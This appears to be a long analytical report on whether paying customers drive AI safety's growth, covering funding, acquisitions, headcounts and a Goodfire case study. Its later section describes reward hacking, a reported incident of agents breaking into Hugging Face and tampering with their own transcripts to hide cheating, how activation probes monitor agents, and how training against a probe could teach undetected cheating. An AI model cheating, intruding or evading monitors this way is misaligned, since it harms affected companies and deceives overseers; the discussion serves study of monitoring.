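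The reasons general investors gave changed over the period. In 2024, Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed described Goodfire's tools as something software developers would use to build with AI. By March 2025, SplxAI's backers saw a growing opportunity in securing agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *SplxAI gets $7M to block prompt injection attacks on AI agents* (2025). Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* explains the firm's investment in Gray Swan by arguing that companies will mostly confine agents to small projects and test environments until the agents are secure. These statements are good evidence that investors expected companies deploying agents to pay for protection, but weaker evidence that those companies were already paying.

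Several investors backed more than one of these companies. Lightspeed invested in Goodfire and Virtue AI, Wing in Goodfire and Gray Swan, and Norwest in Zenity and Alice. They may have studied the market closely and liked what they found. But because of this overlap, the 15 rounds reflect fewer than 15 independent judgements that these companies would find customers, and much of the funding could disappear at once if a few firms changed their minds.

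### Donors gave more

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 13 donors and grantmaking organisations. The amounts in its November 2026 version add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The next table compares these totals with the venture rounds.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, all 13 funders | $566M | $1,852M (expected) |
| All rounds in the first table | $185M | $585M |
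| Without the six AI security companies | $130M | $402M |
| Also without Irregular, Alice, Gray Swan and Haize Labs | $50M | $222M |
| Goodfire alone | $50M | $150M |

On the broadest definition, venture investment equaled about a third of philanthropic giving in both years. Without the six security companies, it was a little over a fifth, and on the next definition it was 9% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Venture investment and donations both more than tripled between the two years, with investment rising by about $400 million and donations by about $1.3 billion.

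The philanthropic figures are rough. The bulletin's author calls many best guesses, and the same money can appear twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Not all of the money went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that AI received about 86% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year. The expected total for 2026 includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. If none of that $250 million arrived, donations would still come to about $1.6 billion, and the broadest venture total would be 37% of that amount.

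The figures also don't show what anyone spent in a given year, because a startup can spend one funding round over several years and large grants also cover long periods. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

Most of the growth in philanthropy comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. One of its grants, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is larger than any round in the table. Alignment research of this kind is among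 the hardest work for companies to sell.

Investors have more money in total than donors, but donors put more of theirs into AI safety. These sums therefore weaken one of the arguments for startups, that investors have far more money. Coefficient Giving has also become quicker. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Manifund's complaint about slow fundraising from donors may still hold for small organisations, but the organisations Coefficient Giving favours can now raise money about as fast as a startup can.

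Venture capital brought new funders to AI safety. The bulletin's July 2026 version noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had been funding AI safety for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet led to much money from new donors. Lightspeed, Sequoia and B Capital, by contrast, are not traditional AI safety funders. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Goodfire and Irregular would still have investors, but most nonprofits in the field would lack a similar source of money.

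Investors also bring people who can choose what to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by someone recruiting for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. It argues that too few people can find and check projects, so a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but Coefficient Giving's leadership also describes staff time as the main limit on its work. Venture firms' staff relieve this shortage a little, but only for work that somebody might buy.

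Philanthropic funding also comes partly from commercial AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and will probably be one of the two main channels for a wave of new Silicon Valley giving, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. As more of this money arrives, customers who buy AI will indirectly be paying for safety research, even if they never buy a safety product. That would be a commercial cause of the field's growth separate from demand for safeguards.

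Donors' money is also getting harder to distinguish from commercial investment. Coefficient Giving now invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect. The charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The funder Macroscopic invests for profit in its areas of interest, and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, makes both grants and venture investments. A future table of venture rounds could easily include a lot of donors' money, which would not be a sign of commercial demand.

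### Who bought the companies

Most acquirers of these startups have so far come from the security industry. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, F5 bought CalypsoAI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. The exception is OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo.

These buyers already supplied security products to thousands of businesses, and buying a startup gave them something new to sell to those customers. F5 turned CalypsoAI's technology into products that filter what AI systems do and test them by attacking them. Ho, the Goodfire founder, had warned that established software firms would have this advantage in monitoring. Because the buyers talk to security departments every day, their purchases are firmer evidence of a market than funding rounds are, though mostly of a market for AI security.

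A sale can also change what the staff work on. Robust Intelligence's team became the core of a Cisco group called Foundation AI, which in 2025 released a language model for cybersecurity that anyone could download. The team was still publishing, but its best-known product helped defend computer networks rather than prevent misbehaviour by AI. Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI raises a question about independence. Its open-source tools help developers test AI applications (SiliconANGLE, *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform*, 2025) and are used on models from many companies. OpenAI said it would keep the tools open source, but their owner now has an interest in how its own models score.

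Sale prices affect whether investors will keep funding these startups. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI. If a fund had invested $5 million in such a company and held 15% at the time of sale, it would get back $27 million, just over five times its money. That is a good result, but the two winners in the hypothetical fund described earlier had to return 27 times. A return that large would require a much bigger sale or a stock market listing. The closest example so far is OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported.

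## What headcounts show

According to the most detailed public count, startups employed about 11% of the people doing technical AI safety work in September 2025. That is too few for paying customers to have been the main cause of the field's growth up to then. But the count leaves out many people at AI security companies and frontier labs, and it predates more than 70% of the venture money in the funding table. Startups also hired some of their senior researchers from other safety organisations, which does not make the field bigger.

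### How the count works

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time researchers count as one. His totals were 604 FTEs in technical work, such as interpretability and evaluation, at 67 organisations, and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy, at 49.

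His first version had 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. It listed the research group Apart twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader asked why. The corrected version lists Apart once, with 30 people.

McAleese found the organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He estimated each organisation's size by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and making what he calls an intuitive guess. For the frontier labs he relied mainly on their safety research, and he tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

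In 2022 he had estimated that the field had about 400 people, 300 of them technical. On these figures, the technical side doubled in three years and the non-technical side grew fivefold. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from better searching. One reader noticed that the new data showed more than 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while the 2022 version had shown fewer than 50.

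McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical FTEs since 2010 and estimated growth of 21% a year. This is a weak measure of hiring, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. For example, his data list 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind for every year since its founding in 2010. All the growth in the curve comes from new organisations, so the method misses hiring by older employers and exaggerates the part played by startups, most of which are new.

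*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) estimated that the number of working safety researchers was growing by about 25% a year, which is close to McAleese's estimate. Ryan Kidd helps run the training programme MATS and supplied some of McAleese's data on organisations, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

### The startups on the list

Ten organisations on the technical list are startups.

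| Startup | Founded | McAleese's category | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | Interpretability | 29 |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Miscellaneous | 10 |
| Realm Labs | 2023 | AI security | 6 |
| Tilde | 2024 | Interpretability | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | Interpretability | 4 |
| Lakera | 2021 | AI security | 3 |
| Gray Swan | 2024 | AI security | 3 |
| Virtue AI | 2024 | AI security | 3 |
| Softmax | 2025 | Multi-agent alignment | 3 |
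| Aligned AI | 2022 | Miscellaneous | 2 |
| Total | | | 68 |

Those 68 FTEs are 11% of the technical total. Only Goodfire, Lakera, Gray Swan and Virtue AI also appear in the funding table, and together they have 38 FTEs, or 6% of that total.

Startups have a larger share of technical staff among young organisations. Organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 have 107 technical FTEs, and 47 of them (44%) are at startups. Goodfire has 29 of those 47, and without it the startups' share falls to 23%.

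The startups' share also depends heavily on the starting year. It falls to 22% if organisations founded in 2023 are included, with seven startups accounting for 53 of 243 technical FTEs. That year the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, almost as many as the seven startups combined. The evaluation nonprofit METR (31) and Apollo Research (19) were also founded in 2023.

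Those 53 people account for about 8% of the whole field's growth of roughly 700 people since 2022. About 400 of the 700 were in non-technical work, where McAleese lists no startups, only think tanks, regulators and campaign groups, which a customer who wants a safer agent has little reason to pay for.

The mix of jobs is also not what one would expect if customers were driving the growth. Security and monitoring are the easiest safety products to sell, but McAleese counts only 21 technical FTEs in AI security and one monitoring organisation, with four people. The security count is weaker evidence because he left out most security companies. His 100 FTEs in evaluation all worked for the AI Security Institute, METR or Apollo, then still a nonprofit. Among organisations founded in 2024 and 2025, more than half of the FTEs (57 of 107) worked on interpretability, which had few proven products.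 Investors funded about two-thirds of the interpretability jobs at these organisations, mostly at Goodfire.

### People missing from the count

One critic, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many others do safety work at universities and companies that do not use the label. The critic also said his centre had about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had counted 10. McAleese agreed that his total was a stand-in for the size of the field. He also overcounted in places. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on risks from very advanced AI.

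The figures for security startups look particularly low. McAleese gives Lakera and Gray Swan three people each, although Lakera had raised $20 million a year earlier. He may have meant to count only their safety researchers, but his list also omits nine of the 13 companies in the funding table, including the model tester Irregular. One of the nine, &Truth, did not yet exist. McAleese lists only one of the six venture-funded security startups that Kidd names, Virtue AI. Kidd also puts the number of organisations promoting AI safety at about 150, compared with McAleese's 116.

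McAleese probably missed even more people at the labs. He lists 85 technical FTEs there: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) counted far more for a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts her tally at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three labs and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear, and her number may include people who moderate content or write policy. It also dates from March 2026, six months after McAleese's.

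The startups' share changes a lot when these people are added. The 100 extra security staff in the table below are hypothetical.

| Who is included | Startup FTEs | All FTEs | Startups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical list | 68 | 604 | 11% |
| Technical and non-technical lists | 68 | 1,104 | 6% |
| Technical list, plus 100 people at security startups | 168 | 704 | 24% |
| Technical list, with Olson's figure for the labs | 68 | 892 | 8% |
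| Both changes to the technical list | 168 | 992 | 17% |
| Technical list, with Apollo as a startup | 87 | 604 | 14% |

The last row shows how reclassification could affect future headcounts. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, so it would probably count as a startup in a new headcount. That would raise the startups' share from 11% to 14% even if nobody had taken a new job.

Startups could have held half of all technical jobs only if McAleese missed 468 of their staff and nobody else. AI security companies may well have employed that many people in 2025, but only if the total includes salespeople and engineers whose products have little to do with harm from AI itself. McAleese also certainly missed people outside startups. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers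 at the big labs and universities. If the field is that large, startups would need well over a thousand safety staff to make up half of it.

### Papers at the big conferences

Research papers provide a check that doesn't rely on how organisations describe themselves. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, the share of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures come from a language model that classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract. Safety overlaps with related subjects such as fairness, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend.

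| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew fastest in 2024, when it almost quadrupled. Researchers had to submit those papers by May 2024, and they had done most of the work earlier. The first round in the funding table was Lakera's in July 2024. Venture capital on the scale of the past two years therefore cannot explain that rise, though it may have helped sustain the growth afterwards.

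Most of the growth also came from outside the organisations that usually appear in headcounts. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, too few to change the result much. So the critic who said that McAleese missed people without the safety label was almost certainly right, and many of those people work at universities.

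MATS, the Quebec research institute Mila, and Google DeepMind led the most safety papers over the whole period, and none of them is a startup. Authors thanked Coefficient Giving in 120 papers, more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was second, with 10.

Paper counts are also biased, because companies have reasons to keep their work secret. Only 53 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were about monitoring, which several startups sell. An engineer who spends a year building a monitoring product may publish less than a doctoral student, or nothing at all. The count is therefore better evidence that academic interest grew without venture money than that startups contributed little.

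### Newcomers and people who moved

Working out how many people a startup has added to the field requires tracking the jobs its employees left as well as the ones they took. If a startup hires four people from other safety organisations and six from outside the field, the field grows by six. If the old employers then fill three of the four vacancies with newcomers to the field, it grows by nine. But if two of the six outsiders would otherwise have taken safety jobs elsewhere, and nobody else fills those jobs, the startup accounts for only seven of the nine.

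Lee Sharkey has worked for three organisations on McAleese's list, but his moves between them did not increase the number of people in the field. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, he was a research engineer at Conjecture, then co-founded Apollo, and is now a principal investigator at Goodfire. Lucius Bushnaq also left Apollo's interpretability team for Goodfire.

They took with them a line of research called parameter decomposition, an attempt to split the numbers that make up a neural network into parts that each do something a person can understand. Lee Sharkey's profile on a research forum lists a first paper on the method, which Apollo published in January 2025. His team at Goodfire has since continued the work.

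Apollo's plans have changed. *About Apollo* lists its current work as studying scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), advising governments, and a tool for monitoring AI agents, but not interpretability. So Goodfire's investors seem to have taken over funding research that donors used to support. But Apollo is hiring for many other roles, and if people new to the field fill them, the field will still have grown.

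Goodfire also recruited people from outside the field. Daniel Balsam, like his co-founder Eric Ho, came from the recruiting company RippleMatch, according to Contrary Research. Goodfire describes a team that includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir. The interpretability researchers were already in the field, but an engineer from Palantir probably was not, and a professor might count either way. The company doesn't say how many of each it has.

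The movers' seniority matters. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations were short of people who could supervise others. Even well-funded organisations could take on only as many junior researchers as their senior staff could mentor. Many therefore hired only people who needed little supervision and turned away promising beginners.

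If a startup hires a junior researcher from a nonprofit, the nonprofit should be able to find a replacement, because many people want to enter the field. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% three years later, according to Kidd. But a nonprofit that loses a senior researcher may be unable to replace them, and may have to hire fewer juniors as well. The field could then shrink at first, even though the startup has grown. The loss is smaller if the senior researcher keeps teaching, as Sharkey does by mentoring MATS fellows while working at Goodfire.

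AI labs do this too. OpenAI filled a safety job advertised at $555,000 by hiring from Anthropic (*OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*, 2026). A count of the labs' hires would therefore need the same correction as a count of the startups' hires.

Kidd thinks the field cannot grow much faster without new organisations, because founders recruit and train people who would otherwise do something else. One reader replied that anyone who only wants a bigger field could join an existing employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which "can consume tons of talent". If the reader is right, many of a startup's recruits could have found safety work anyway. The MATS interviews partly support Kidd, since they showed that even well-established organisations sometimes could not get approval for new posts they had the capacity to fill. But his argument applies to nonprofits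 as much as to companies, so it does not specifically support venture capital.

Donors also paid for some of the training that startups rely on. MATS reports that about 10% of its 446 fellows, or around 45 people, have co-founded AI safety startups, though its examples include the nonprofit Timaeus as well as the company Theorem. Most participants in such programmes seem to be new to the field's training schemes. Of 647 people who had taken part in nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, only 12% had previously done another.

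### From dollars to people

Most of the venture money arrived after McAleese's count, so the estimate below covers how many people it could employ. It is in person-years (one person working full-time for a year) and uses Goodfire's $150 million round as an example. The costs are assumptions, not Goodfire's own figures.

Suppose the startup pays its average employee $250,000, less than half of what OpenAI advertised for its senior safety job, and spends another $100,000 on taxes, benefits and office space. Computing is harder to estimate because experiments on large models can be very expensive. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, so computing comes to 80% of pay. At the same ratio, the startup would spend $200,000 on computing per employee, bringing the total to $550,000 per employee each year.

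The $150 million would then pay for about 273 person-years, or 91 people for three years. If computing cost twice as much as pay, the total per person would rise to $850,000 a year, and the money would employ 59 people over the same period.

Goodfire's headcount has so far grown much more slowly than its funding. McAleese counted 29 FTEs, and TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, listed 40 employees about four months after the round. A Simplify profile updated in October 2026 or later gives a range of 51 to 200. The difference may reflect hiring in between.

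Not all of these employees do safety research. Of the 23 jobs Goodfire was advertising when TrueUp checked, 13 were in marketing, sales, business operations or personnel. A company needs such people to sell anything, and a research nonprofit needs administrators too, but a count of safety researchers should exclude them.

If two-thirds of the 91 people do safety work, and half of those would have done it elsewhere anyway, the $150 million adds about 30 people to the field for three years. That is roughly $1.6 million for each additional person-year.

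By the same rough calculation, the $585 million raised in the funding table's 2026 rounds could employ about 355 people for three years. If the technical field kept growing at Kidd's 25% a year from McAleese's 604, it would gain about 576 people over three years. If all 355 were newcomers doing safety work, they would make up more than 60% of that growth, and venture capital would be its main source. If only a third were, as in the Goodfire example, they would make up about a fifth. The real share is probably even lower, because nearly a third of the $585 million went to companies that mainly sell AI security.

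## Goodfire: the history of one interpretability company

Goodfire set out in 2024 to make AI systems safe by understanding how they work inside. By late 2026 it was also offering its methods for the life sciences and robotics, which have little to do with AI safety. Its clearest safety product, a monitor that catches AI models cheating, is mainly useful to companies that train or run their own models. The monitor is therefore weak evidence that ordinary firms deploying agents pay for the field's growth. Investors have also funded basic research that Goodfire publishes for anyone to use.

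One company's history can show the order in which things happened, which is hard to see in totals of money and staff. It can also disprove a general rule, such as that investors never fund research that has no buyer. It cannot show how safety startups usually turn out, and Goodfire is not typical, since it raised all of the interpretability money in the funding table.

### From steering models to a platform

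Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Thomas McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. McGrath, the chief scientist, had worked at DeepMind on what people could learn from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. An early version of Goodfire's home page, titled *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, gives the company's mission as solving "the technical alignment problem for powerful AI systems".

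The company's first product was Ember, an interface that Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes as a tool for making neural networks more transparent and steerable. When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs. For example, if a developer adds a pattern associated with formal language, the model's answers should become more formal without retraining.

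Before developers can steer a model, they have to find the patterns in its activations. Goodfire looked for them with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that represent those activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each pattern will stand for something a person can name. In January 2025 Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models for anyone to use.

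Goodfire soon applied its methods beyond language models. It announced a partnership with Radical AI in materials science in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September. In January 2026 it reported using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's.

Goodfire had its first blue-chip customers by its February 2026 funding round, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath. A couple of those customers had discovered the company through the founders' August 2024 appearance on the same podcast. By September 2026, when it published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, Goodfire was selling a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

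The version for language models is the most relevant to safety, but its purpose still depends on the customer. One developer might use it to find out why a chatbot encourages a distressed user, and another to find out why a chatbot is too wordy. The life sciences version serves research and medicine. Interpretability might also prevent accidents with robots, but making a robot handle objects more reliably mostly just improves the product.

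Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. The company predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples, and tested fixes that preserved the broader improvements. This work shows how closely safety and quality can be connected, because a developer would want to do it whether it was worried about a catastrophe or only about user complaints. The project depended on training tools that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, had made public.

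Ho had argued for such tools in Goodfire's July 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had noticed that its behaviour felt "off". Ho thought better debugging tools might have let OpenAI find the cause before the release.

The move into science looks like the sideways pull that Hobbhahn warned about, and the prospect of sales may have encouraged it. But sales were not the only reason, because McGrath was already interested in learning from AI models when he was at DeepMind, before Goodfire had investors or customers.

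### A monitor for models that cheat

Reward hacking happens when an AI model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might find the expected answers and copy them into the program. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so a model rewarded for this is likely to do it again.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation without being caught, and models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

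In September Goodfire reported tests of three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, though its definition seems broad. Some models copied solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem themselves, which is clearly cheating. But Goodfire's description also includes models that recognised they were in an evaluation or reasoned about hidden tests, neither of which is cheating in itself.

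Finding the cheats is hard because agents produce so much text. One Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. A second language model can read transcripts, but Goodfire considers this slow and prohibitively expensive. The transcripts may also show nothing suspicious if the agent can control what it writes in its reasoning. Goodfire therefore uses a small program called a probe to examine the agent's activations.

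A standard probe takes the activations at one point in the model, a list of numbers called h. It has a weight for each of these numbers, and the list of weights is called w. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, b, which determines how high the total must be to count as suspicious. Finally, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

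score = σ(w·h + b)

To choose the weights, researchers need runs already labelled as cheating or honest. A simple method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations of the honest runs from those of the cheating runs. Goodfire found its signal this way, using simple synthetic code examples. Another common method starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to move the scores of cheating runs closer to 1 and those of honest runs closer to 0.

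Suppose that h contains only three numbers instead of thousands. They average (3, 2, 2) in cheating runs and (1, 2, 1) in honest runs, so subtracting gives w = (2, 0, 1). The middle number gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups. If b is −5.5, a run halfway between the two averages scores 0.5. A new run with activations of (2, 5, 2) has a total of 4 + 0 + 2 − 5.5 = 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.62. The run looks slightly more like the cheating runs than the honest ones, and the developer has to decide what score is high enough to raise an alarm.

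Because a signal found in synthetic code could reflect some quirk of the examples, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that activated the signal most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps and back by hiding information it would need later. Both concern gaming a task, which supports Goodfire's interpretation. But they suggest a source of false alarms, because an honest model summarising an article about cheating might produce the same signal.

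Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire was testing its own method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Probes need far less computation than language models. A probe that reads 8,000 activations needs about 16,000 multiplications and additions. A language model that uses 30 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 60 billion, nearly four million times as many. However, only someone who can see the activations can use a probe, and a firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually cannot. The most likely customers are therefore frontier labs and companies that train or run open models. Most firms that deploy agents would benefit only if their supplier ran the probe for them.

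An alarm is more likely to be right when cheating is common. Suppose that 1% of runs involve reward hacking, and that a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, the probe would flag 90 of the 100 cheating runs and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 48% of its 189 alarms would be right. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the catch rate kept at 90%. None of these figures are Goodfire's results.

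| Share of runs that cheat | Honest runs flagged | Cheats caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

A probe will therefore look much more reliable on benchmarks where at least half the runs are cheats than where cheating is rare. Even the probe in the first row could save a developer money, though. If a slower language model checks only the 189 flagged runs instead of all 10,000, the developer spends 98% less on checking but misses the 10 cheats that the probe overlooked.

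Goodfire suggests pausing runs when the probe detects a hack in progress. Developers could also use these detections to find faulty or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and fix them before training the model further.

### Training on the signals

If a developer with a good probe rewards the model for keeping the probe's score low, the model may learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. The developer would then be reassured by a low score while the model kept cheating.

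Goodfire has a broader plan for using interpretability in training, which it calls intentional design. Ho used the term in his 2025 essay. McGrath explained the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, on the day it announced its $150 million round. McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. He wants to see what a model is learning from each example and to choose which lessons it keeps.

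His example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Each text changes the model's internal numbers slightly, and Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide that change into labelled parts. One part might concern arithmetic, another pirate speech, and another an irrelevant habit such as starting sentences with "So".

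The trainer would then keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns the same habit another way, but McGrath says other algorithms work. A user could complain about the pirate talk in plain words, and the system would change the model accordingly. Eventually, a language model with written principles might select what the model in training should learn from every example. So far, Goodfire's techniques are much more limited and mostly handle relatively simple behaviours.

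The plan set off a significant debate in the AI safety community about whether it would compromise interpretability as an independent safety tool, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had discussed using interpretability as a "test set", meaning a test that the model has not been trained on. Guess-and-check may be inefficient, but it keeps that test separate from training. If a model has not been trained to look good on the inside, reassuring interpretability results are real evidence that it is safe.

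McGrath accepts that training directly against a probe can ruin it, but he cites experiments to argue that developers can avoid this. In work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, Goodfire used a probe to provide rewards but ran it on a frozen copy of the model, which read the text written by the model in training. The model in training could affect the copy's activations only by writing different text, so changing its own activations without changing the text would not increase its reward. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

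That is good evidence that a probe can keep working after developers train on it. But hallucination may be an easy case, because a model can earn the reward by expressing uncertainty. A deceptive model might learn to produce text that also misleads the frozen copy.

McGrath's other answer is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training requires tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they run constantly. A test before release can use much slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. He also concedes that different tools may rest on the same assumptions, which would make the test less independent.

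Keeping the tools separate would be difficult in commercial practice too. If the final test finds a problem, the developer will want to fix it, retrain the model and test again. After ten rounds, the developer has in effect selected a model for passing the test, even if it never trained directly on the test's scores. The developer would be Goodfire's customer, and a release date would give it a strong reason to continue until the model passes.

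### Research for anyone to use

Goodfire also publishes research that other companies and nonprofits can use for free. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that AI models are far easier to understand than most researchers believe. He had previously helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. A neuron is a unit in a network that produces a single number, and researchers try to work out what makes that number large.

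Many neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known one, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do that.

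Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. The car-and-cat neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also retrained InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons, with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. He found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the retrained model easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones.

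For language models, Cammarata gives rough figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts each neuron's high and low values as two separate cases, and estimates that neurons serve one main function in about 90% of cases and two related functions in another 7%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the language model it studied. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

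Cammarata believes that many neurons seem to mix different jobs because their roles grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these jobs were unrelated. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that his percentages depend on how much weight weak responses are given and on what counts as one thing.

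*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reported that other researchers were less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called McGrath's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Potts and Nanda had both commented on the essay before it came out.

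Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may be less contradictory than they look, because labeling each neuron does not explain how millions of them together produce an answer.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea more systematically on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. So the model's ability to predict text seems to depend mostly on a small share of strong activations, which leaves much less to explain.

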